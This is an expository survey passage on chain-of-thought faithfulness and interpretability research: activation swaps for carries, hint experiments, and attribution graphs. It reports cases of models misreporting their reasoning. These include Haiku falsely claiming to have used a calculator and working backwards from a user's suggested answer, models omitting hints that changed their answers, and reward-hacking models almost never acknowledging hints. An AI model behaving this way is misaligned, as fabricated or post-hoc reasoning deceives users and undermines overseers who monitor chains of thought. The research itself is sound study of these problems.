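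One of their examples shows how hard the choice can be. The task is to say whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Another circuit might check the first pair and then work out the final answer directly from all four shapes, without ever storing whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, so a mapping that compares those two will recover the second check anyway. Maya's sticker problem has the same difficulty. A researcher would have to rewire part of the circuit to change the second check alone, which is a good reason to doubt that the circuit carries out the natural algorithm.

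Tests on new inputs can expose a mapping that performs too much of the computation itself. The mapping for the mango task did badly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names not used in training. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false result that can persist even when the mapping is linear and is tested on new inputs.

Suppose a language model's activations differ between sentences about a man and sentences about a woman, and changing an unrelated part of the activations makes the model write "are" instead of "is". A linear mapping can combine the two into one quantity. Swapping that quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes "are" more likely, as if the model chose between singular and plural verbs by gender. The researchers trained such a mapping on a small Pythia model, and it worked on sentences outside the mapping's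 training set.

Their second example is the carry in two-digit addition. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the sum 27 + 64 = 91 without the answer, and swapped in the supposed carry from 18 + 11, which has none. If the model uses the carry, its answer should drop to 81. Mappings that only rotate the activations mostly failed this test, but slightly more flexible linear ones did well on new sums. However, when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the mapping had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The mapping had apparently combined something that differs between sums with and without a carry with something else that shifts the answer by 10. Other parts of the model could have made up for the deletion, so the model may normally use these dimensions, but that seems unlikely.

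### Several explanations at once

One could also accept that a network has several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Engineers who can predict and control a network using one explanation may not care that another would work as well. Accepting several explanations is less helpful for judging reports, because a report can be true under one explanation and false under another that is equally useful. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

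Explanations that seem to conflict may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a series of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the next word in the series. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were and running each extraction three times with different words. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits for equally common words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions. Different circuits for rare and common words are therefore not enough to show that the models copy them in different ways.

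These differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. A circuit extracted using one set of words was 99% to 102% as accurate on another extraction's words as on its own. For example, connections that appeared only in circuits for rare words improved accuracy on common words almost as much as on rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each extraction finds one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

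Equal accuracy alone wouldn't show that the circuits share a mechanism, because Clock and Pizza networks also give the same answers. The shared connections are better evidence because they include a disproportionate number of attention heads of kinds already associated with copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. To check that their method can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method distinguished the two behaviors in six models that used different components for them. But the researchers didn't look for differences inside a component, so they could have missed two procedures that use the same heads.

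If this holds more widely, many of the 85 circuits in the first XOR network could be versions of one mechanism. A report that describes steps without saying where they happen would then be easier to check, because there would be fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms to compare it with.

The number of alternatives may also depend on the question. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

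### How much evidence a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. Their answer depends on the network for which the claim is false that would be hardest to tell apart from the real one in the planned experiment. If each trial provides an average of $D$ units of evidence between the two, and the researcher accepts a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim, the average number of trials must be at least

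$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D = 0.01$, this is about 300. If $D$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

$D$ can be zero when only inputs and outputs are studied. He and colleagues describe two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same pattern when read after a fixed delay, so no number of these readings could tell them apart. Also recording one internal unit would give odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

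They also trained thirty networks to read a series of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, which extends XOR to more than two inputs. All thirty got every answer right. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information. A set qualified if swapping its values between two runs changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Networks with perfect accuracy can therefore have circuits of different sizes, though this doesn't show that they used different algorithms, because some may have spread the same information over more units.

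He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer. They established 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted.

The new method is much more careful than the usual practice of estimating a circuit's accuracy from one batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, that practice led to false claims 38% of the time when the circuit fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. But the new method controls only the errors from limited data. Several different sets of three heads can each be enough, and knowing that a set is enough doesn't tell us what its heads compute.

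### Calling a report false

A report clearly conflicts with the evidence if every explanation that passes the tests contradicts it. Suppose the second XOR network could describe its own steps. All four formulas with perfect scores for that network use AND and OR, or their opposites, so all four would contradict a report that it had checked for "only A" and then for "only B". A report that neuron S had supplied the answer would fit only some readings of the four-neuron circuit. Calling that report false would be premature until someone had done the experiment that distinguishes between those readings.

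Showing that a step didn't happen is generally harder than showing that it did. A researcher can show that some pair of heads carries an answer by finding one such pair, but showing that no pair does requires ruling out all of them. In the language models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out each head individually, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair. Even then, the step could involve three heads, or parts of the network outside the heads.

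"The model never computed a carry" is a claim of this kind. A search that finds no carry rules one out only in the places and forms it covered. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a search allowing every possible mapping will always find a carry. The verdict on Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 therefore depends less on the failure to find a carry than on the rough path, which can supply the tens digit without one. "Very probably wrong" is about as strong as that verdict can be until someone tests other accounts of how Haiku adds.

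The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Llama 3.1 8B had said it carried the 1, a researcher relying on the swap between 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 would have marked the report as true. Deleting the supposed carry barely affected the model's addition, which is a good reason to withdraw that mark. But the report could still be true, because the model could compute a carry somewhere else.

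## Sums written out column by column

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 before it described carrying the 1. A model can also write out the columns before it answers. If someone asks it to add 36 and 59 step by step, it might write, "6 + 9 = 15, so I put down 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the sum is 95." The wording is much like Haiku's, but the model can read each step while it computes the next, so the text may help produce the answer.

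### A carry on the page

Suppose $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two digits in column $i$, counting from the right, and $c_i$ is the carry into that column. Column addition gives the digit $y_i$ and the next carry as

$$y_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

The carry is all that one column needs to pass to the next. Someone adding on paper writes a small 1 above the tens and can then forget about the ones. The written 1 is the carry itself, not a description of one she is holding in her head, so she might get the wrong answer if someone rubbed it out. A transformer can use a written "carry 1" in the same way.

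Writing down the carry doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, because the 6 and the 9 are still in the input. The model could ignore the written 1 and work out the carry again, or estimate the whole sum. Even if it does use the 1, the smaller calculation within each column is still unreported. The model might have got 15 from 6 and 9 with a lookup table, a helix or some other method, as it might for a sum without written steps.

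### Sub-answers that appear during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (CoT means chain of thought), tested when models work out intermediate results. They gave nine models puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", after three worked examples in the same format. The models wrote that B = 5 and A = 1 + 5, then answered 6. The researchers trained probes to read each value at every layer and position.

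Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe identified A in 18% of puzzles and B in about half. During the writing, the best probes identified both at least 97% of the time, typically a few tokens before the model wrote each value. Some puzzles included an equation for a third letter that the answer didn't depend on. No probe identified that letter's value more than 44% of the time, so the model probably didn't compute it.

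The researchers then replaced blocks of activations with those from another puzzle. Replacing the block for "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value Qwen wrote for B, but replacing the block for the same equation in the chain changed it. The final answer also depended mostly on the most recent written steps.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the models' computation. Their evidence supports this for the order of the sub-answers, and it is evidence against the idea that Qwen solved the whole puzzle while reading it and then wrote the steps for show. The same order can't be assumed for other tasks, since the answer "Canberra" was readable in Gemma before it had written anything about the Sydney Opera House. The evidence also reveals little about what happens within a step. Replacing the activations at a written 5 has roughly the same effect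 as changing the 5 in the text, which shows that the model uses the number but not how it adds 1 to it.

### Looking for the carry inside Olmo

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry itself in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also published versions from earlier in its training. Dalton compared three versions on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The first had been trained to imitate example answers, the second had then been trained to prefer the better answer in a pair, and the final version had also been rewarded for answers that a program could check.

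Probes at the end of the question identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the imitation-trained version and 74% in the fully trained one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the chain, probes did little or no better than 57%. These results are weak, and even a perfect probe would prove little, because it could be adding the digits itself.

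Dalton therefore tried changing the carry, much as swapping 6 and 9 for 2 and 3 would test whether Haiku carries. The two four-digit sums in each pair differed in the carry into one column. If the model uses an internal carry, replacing it with the one from the other sum should change that column's digit and leave the rest of the answer alone. Dalton tried two methods:

- One method learned from 1,024 pairs which part of the activations to swap. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the imitation-trained version and 12.5% in the fully trained one. It also often disturbed the other digits in the imitation-trained version.
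- The other method replaced all the activations in one late layer for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. It never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

This second swap failed in all 64 attempts, which is good evidence that it would work in fewer than about 5% of similar cases, but much weaker evidence that Olmo doesn't use a carry. The model may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than Dalton replaced, or store it in a form that the first method couldn't learn. It may also read the carry from the text, in which case there may be no single internal copy to swap. Or it may add without using a carry. Dalton accepts that the results can't distinguish between most of these explanations.

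The experiments would be more informative if the same methods had found a carry in a large model known to use one. Satariyan and colleagues changed digits by copying a carry-like state, but in small transformers trained only to multiply. Dalton's second method may not have failed completely. In 15 pairs of chains that Olmo had written itself, replacing the activations raised the odds of the expected digit over the original digit by roughly 20% to 50%. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the sample was small and the main test had failed.

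So if Olmo writes "carry 1", these experiments don't show whether it carried a 1 internally. But they do make it hard to argue that it did on the grounds that probes can read a carry.

### Giving one model another's working

Dalton found clearer evidence that Olmo uses what it has written. The fully trained version got 93.1% of sums right with a chain and 86.9% without one, counting only sums it finished both ways. The difference was statistically significant only for this version, but Dalton couldn't show that the chain helped it more than it helped the imitation-trained version.

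Dalton also gave each version chains that the others had written. On 77 sums, all three versions were most accurate with chains from the fully trained version. Later training therefore seems to have improved how the model writes chains more than how it reads them. In a separate test on 100 mostly easy sums, replacing the imitation-trained version's chains with the fully trained version's raised accuracy from 89% to 96% when the imitation-trained version read them, and from 91% to 95% when the fully trained version did.

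Yet the two readers got 99% and 98% of the same sums right with no chain. In ten cases, both could answer correctly on their own, but the imitation-trained version had written a chain with a wrong answer. Given that chain, the imitation-trained version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the fully trained version seven times. The chain clearly affected the answers, but the readers may have just copied the total at its end, without using the columns that led to it.

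To find out which statements mattered, Dalton stopped the model from attending to one statement at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. Blocking statements that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", had larger effects in the preference-trained and fully trained versions than in the imitation-trained one. Blocking lines that contained only punctuation or repeated the question had small effects in all three. In the same test on subtraction, the versions differed less in how much they relied on statements about borrowing.

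The difference is less clear when the models write the rest of the chain themselves. Hiding only the statement that used the carry disrupted them little more than hiding a random statement, because the carry usually also appeared in the previous line. Hiding both lines reduced the fully trained version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair of lines reduced it to 78.6%. The imitation-trained version fell from 92.9% to 57.1% with the carry lines hidden, but only to 89.3% with a random pair hidden. So later training made the models' predictions more sensitive to written carries, but this test doesn't show that it made the models more dependent on them. Hiding both lines also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry can't explain all of the damage.

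### Four ways to tamper with a chain

Most tests of whether an answer depends on its chain go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their illustration is a model that works out 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. A researcher can:

- cut the chain off after the first line and ask for the answer
- change 120 to 100 and let the model continue
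- reword the chain, for instance by writing "times" for ×
- replace the chain with rows of dots.

If the model still answers 120 after the first two changes, it probably didn't need the chain. If rewording the chain makes the answer wrong, the model may have been relying on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice. If dots work as well as words, the chain may only have given the model more time to compute.

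The researchers tried all four on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain changed the final answer to more than 60% of algebra word problems, but to less than 10% of the questions in three sets on school science. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, and the model was no more accurate with dots than with no chain.

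They also gave models of different sizes sums of two to sixteen numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain, and models of every size did so more often on easier sums. A model that can do a sum in one pass needs its written steps less. This helps to reconcile Kudo's puzzles, whose answers weren't readable in advance, with Dalton's easy sums, which the models could do without writing anything.

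Cutting a chain short itself causes some of the errors in Dalton's results. On the 100 mostly easy sums, the models were right about 20% of the time after reading two-thirds of a chain, compared with 98% or 99% after reading none of it. A model interrupted after "6 + 9 = 15" may answer 15, even if it could have answered 95 before it began. Under the test's logic, such errors make the last third of the chain look essential.

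Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned three of the tests into scores based on the probability of the model's original answer. If that probability is $p$ with the chain and $p_0$ without it, the necessity score is

$$\frac{\ln p - \ln p_0}{-(\ln p + \ln p_0)}.$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a score of 0.91, and no change gives 0. A second score measures the effect of rewording the chain. A third measures the effect of replacing the chain with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated puzzle, which is a more natural filler than dots.

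Liu and colleagues checked the scores on copies of another Olmo model that they had trained to have known faults. One copy wrote its reasoning in a code, and the rewording score detected this. Another wrote about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer, which showed up in the replacement score. A third received the answer in the question and then wrote reasoning to match, and its necessity score fell. This case was easy to detect because the question still contained the answer when they removed the reasoning. The signals also varied with the puzzle and the amount of training, and the signal for coded reasoning sometimes faded. They say that reasoning without these faults may still be unfaithful.

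### Dependence and description

Passing all these tests would show that the answer depends on what the chain says, but not that the chain correctly describes how the model got the answer. A model could write out every column, ignore them all, get 95 by combining a rough path and an exact one, write "so the sum is 95", and then copy 95 into its answer. Changing the 95 in the chain would change the answer and rewording the chain wouldn't, so the answer would depend on the chain even though the chain's account of the columns was false.

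Conversely, a chain can be true even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A person might add 36 and 59 by columns in her head, then write the same columns down for a teacher. Her written account would be correct, even though changing it wouldn't change the answer she already had. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful, but argue that there is less reason to expect it to be. They also acknowledge that they had no separate way to find out what the model was doing, which they would need to check the description.

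Testing individual steps is more informative than testing whether the whole chain matters. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a step and checks whether the model still gives its original answer. It calls steps with little effect "decorative". But a useful step could also look decorative. With Dalton's two lines about a carry, for example, the model could do without one as long as it had the other.

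Researchers can also examine a model's internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote a chain of reasoning. Removing them had similarly large effects in both cases, while the features active only with the chain added almost nothing. Writing out the reasoning may therefore leave much of the underlying computation the same. The chain could still be accurate, because a model could use the same features to do one small sum after another.

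### When the model notices the change

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, demonstrates a more serious problem with testing individual steps. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To add 111 and 435, for example, it writes that 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers prepared 256 chains in this format and changed one number at a time. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that relies on the text should continue with 641.

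On average, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it still gave the original sum about half the time. By the usual interpretation, the model did not use many of the steps it wrote to reach its answer.

But when the researchers let the model keep writing, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of a sample of 60 chains and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In another 13% it gave the right answer even though its steps led to a different one, with no mention of the mismatch. In the remaining 10% it added an unjustified step that cancelled the error. For example, when 252 + 175 had been changed to 252 + 500, it subtracted 325.

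To test whether detecting the error changed how the model calculated, Kang and colleagues recorded which positions it attended to in ordinary sums, then forced it to use the same attention pattern on a chain with a changed number. In the step that adds the tens, the model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not forced. Forcing it to use patterns from other altered chains gave 14.7%, so forcing alone doesn't explain the rise. Apparently the model normally relies on the written number but attends to other positions when it detects an error.

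If editing a written step doesn't change the final answer, that doesn't prove the step was for show, because the error may have been noticed and corrected. Suppose someone is adding on paper and another person changes her 511 to 611 while she is looking away. If she notices and still writes the correct total, 541, it doesn't follow that she had been ignoring her working. Her habit of checking makes her answer depend less on the altered figure, but it doesn't make her account of an ordinary sum false.

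Still, the 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure what happens in ordinary sums, because a model would rarely, by itself, attend as if nothing were wrong while reading an obvious error. The effect was also weaker for most other steps. Kang and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers may not be able to measure the role of a written step without changing it. If so, another possible explanation for Dalton's failed swaps is that Olmo detected a mismatch between the new carry and the digits in the text and restored the old carry.

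### Errors as evidence

Researchers can avoid disturbing the model by studying the mistakes it makes on its own. If someone adds column by column and has an independent chance $s$ of making a mistake in each column, she will get a sum with $c$ columns right with probability $(1-s)^c$. If $s$ is 1%, she will get about 90% of ten-column sums right and about 55% of sixty-column sums.

According to Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, this formula doesn't fit language models well. They propose that a model's attention picks up a little from irrelevant digits, and that these small errors add up until they push the model into writing the wrong token. They derive a formula with two adjustable numbers, $r$ for the amount of noise and $q$ for how many wrong tokens are plausible. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

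$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.001$, accuracy stays near 100% for sums of up to ten digits, then drops quickly to 67% at thirty digits and 24% at sixty.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models that can reason in writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted nearly everything, including multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added numbers without being given a method. They suspected that the model was using different procedures for numbers of different lengths. They then told it to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, pass the carries along, and turn the result back into a number. They left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering a method the model had already learned. The formula then fitted all three models.

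This supports their suspicion, and it resembles what Siegler found when he sorted children's sums by the method they reported. But the new instructions also told the model that it wasn't expected to use code, which the original ones hadn't mentioned, so the procedure may not have been the only change. The best fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave $q = 0.56$, which is hard to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. More importantly, a formula that fits eight different tasks can't identify the procedure for any one of them. At most, a good fit suggests that a model does much the same thing at every length.

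The kinds of sums a model gets wrong may be more informative than its error rate. Dalton's three versions of Olmo got at least 96.8% right when a carry ran through every column, but 66% to 74% when the digits only looked as if they would produce a long run of carries. Someone who adds column by column has no obvious reason to find the second kind harder. The pattern is closer to the misjudged borderline carries that Bie and colleagues found in larger models. However, Dalton's figures combine answers with and without chains, and some sums with long runs of carries, such as 9999 + 1, are easy for other reasons.

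Errors would be more useful if researchers compared them with the written steps. Raju and Netrapalli had the models print every intermediate list but scored only the final number. If Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes writes a wrong carry on its own, researchers could check whether the final sum is wrong in the matching column. If that digit is usually wrong, the model was probably using the carries it wrote. If it is usually right, the model must have got the digit from somewhere else.

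## A square root, a cosine and a suggested answer

In column addition, a researcher can change a written result and see whether the sum changes. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a written result in each of three chains of thought, all of which read like ordinary arithmetic. Haiku seems to have calculated one result by the method it wrote down, guessed another, and worked backwards to the third from an answer the user had suggested.

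### A calculation and a guess

The first chain needed the square root of 0.64, which is easy to find from the root of 64. That root is 8, and moving the decimal point gives 0.8. The attribution graph shows that Haiku gets its answer from the root of 64, so the chain accurately describes this step. The chain doesn't show how Haiku got the root of 64, which it may have memorized.

The second chain needed the cosine of 23,423. With the angle in radians, someone working by hand would first subtract 3,727 full turns of about 6.283 each, leaving 5.568, whose cosine is about 0.755. Haiku can't do this, at least not directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, so the claim is false regardless of the graph. Judging by the graph, Haiku doesn't seem to have calculated the number in any other way either. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the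 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for whether it is true.

They can't rule out a calculation that the graph missed. For example, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. Its answer would still be a guess, though a slightly better one.

### Working backwards from 4

In the third chain, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. This time the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

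Someone solving the problem would find the cosine $c$ first and then $5c$. In the graph, Haiku goes the other way:

$$5c = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

Features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 feed into a group of features that turns 4/5 into 0.8. This group makes an 8 more likely as the next digit. The 5 comes partly from the question and partly from the words "Multiplying this by 5", which Haiku had already written.

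By coincidence, the true cosine also rounds to 0.8. A reader who checked that step with a calculator might well have accepted it, so checking the arithmetic does not reliably catch this kind of reasoning.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing any group weakened the groups after it. Haiku was less likely to write the 8 without the features for 4/5 or those that favour writing an 8. Suppressing the features for the user's 4, for the 5 or for the division also moved its answer away from 0.8.

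They then varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's chain consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and gave the right answer. Anyone can run this test without looking inside the model, and it is good evidence that only the cosine chain depended on the suggestion. But a model's answer would also change with the suggestion if it copied the user's number into the last line and made up the rest. Support for the more specific claim that Haiku divided by 5 comes from the graph and the suppression tests.

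These experiments show where the 0.8 came from, but not what Haiku did with it. Haiku may have multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, or it may have copied the user's 4. The chain could therefore be wrong about how Haiku got 0.8 but still be right about the multiplication.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The problem is somewhat artificial, and they began with a clear guess about what they would find, while an auditor often wouldn't have one. They also can't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all, because their method doesn't trace what directs the model's attention. They suspect that features related to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, play a role.

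They also wonder whether unfaithful chains share internal signs that a program could learn to detect. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) have since trained a classifier to do this in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses features extracted at each word of the chain with a method related to the Jacobian lens, and they report that it also works on other datasets and kinds of model. But such a classifier learns from labelled chains, so it can also learn the mistakes in the labels.

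### Hints that models don't mention

Three chains from one model can't show how often this happens. Researchers mostly estimate this with hint experiments, in which they add a cue to a question, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its chain mentions the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) explains that this counts against a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the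 chain.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen's team used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. In models that had learned to exploit hints for reward during training, the acknowledgment rate stayed below 2%.

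Young then ran a similar experiment on twelve openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The hint always pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

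| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than those that appealed to authority or consistency, perhaps because rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer key, seems more worth mentioning than a professor's opinion.

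These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges probably applied different standards. When Young used a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. The percentages also depend on which text is examined. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

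Some answers also change by chance. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports two runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 198 hard questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong in the first run and 16 of those right in the second. If the second run had included hints to the right answers, researchers could have mistakenly attributed all 16 changes to the hints. Young's experiment is less vulnerable to this mistake because a model is less likely to switch by chance to one particular wrong answer.

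### What a missing hint leaves open

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. When told that a professor favours C, it switches to C and writes an argument about chemical bonds that doesn't mention the professor. The argument omits something that affected the answer, but a hint experiment can't distinguish between two ways the model may have reached C. It may have copied C from the hint and then written an argument to fit, in which case the argument misdescribes the procedure. Or the hint may have made it look more closely at C and find an argument that decided its answer. The written argument would then describe part of the procedure correctly.

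The shoppers who chose stockings may likewise have reported a real comparison while missing the influence of position.

A chain that acknowledges the professor could still be wrong about everything else. A hint experiment also can't catch inaccurate explanations that don't depend on a hint, such as Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 and its claim to have used a calculator. Disclosure rates therefore help us decide whether models can be trusted to mention outside influences, but they are poor estimates of how often chains describe the wrong procedure.

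### Answers that come before the chain

In the cosine problem, Haiku's prompt contained the answer 4. A model might also arrive at an answer by itself before it starts to write. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small Gemma and Qwen models. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport, and trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations just before the chain of thought began.

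They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random question that the model later answered "yes" above a random one that it answered "no", so chance is 0.5. On questions about sport, social behaviour and historical anachronisms, the best probes scored above 0.9 for almost every model. On logic problems, they scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out their reasoning also helped the models most on the logic problems. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on those problems, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

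To see whether these early signals affected the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This reversed the answer more often than random pushes of the same size. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tried, the pushes rarely reversed the answer.

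Larger reasoning models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a second language model that read only the text written so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but at less similar rates for GPT-OSS-120B. The probes also found a large shift in almost all chains where the model backtracked or changed its mind, so those passages were probably not just for show.

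Researchers have also found early signals of other kinds of decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Altering the model's activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain often justified the new decision. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the chain predicted whether a model would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain.

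An answer that a probe can read early isn't necessarily settled. Cox and colleagues' probes worked best on the anachronisms task, yet every model changed its answer on that task more than half the time when they replaced its chain of thought with a misleading one. The early signal may be a strong leaning that written reasoning can still overturn.

Even if the model reaches its answer before writing the chain, the chain may correctly describe how it got there. The model might first combine the facts that Mbappé plays football and that "studs up" describes a football tackle, and then write down the same two facts. A probe that predicts only "yes" or "no" can't show whether the model combined those facts or relied on a vague impression that the sentence sounds right.

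### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. By their standard, a chain is faithful only if its reasoning is correct, the answer depends on it, and it includes everything relevant that influenced the answer.

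They expect chains to fail this standard because a transformer carries out many computations in parallel, and several may support the same answer. A chain is a single sequence of text, so it will usually describe one route and leave out the others, such as Haiku's direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this makes a chain incomplete, which is different from unfaithful. Any readable account of a large computation has to leave things out. They measured whether chains that don't mention a hint can still carry its influence. Let $c$ be the chain that a model writes without the hint, $c_h$ the chain it writes with the hint, and $p$ the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. They split the hint's effect into two parts:

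$$\text{direct} = p(\text{hint}, c) - p(\text{no hint}, c),$$
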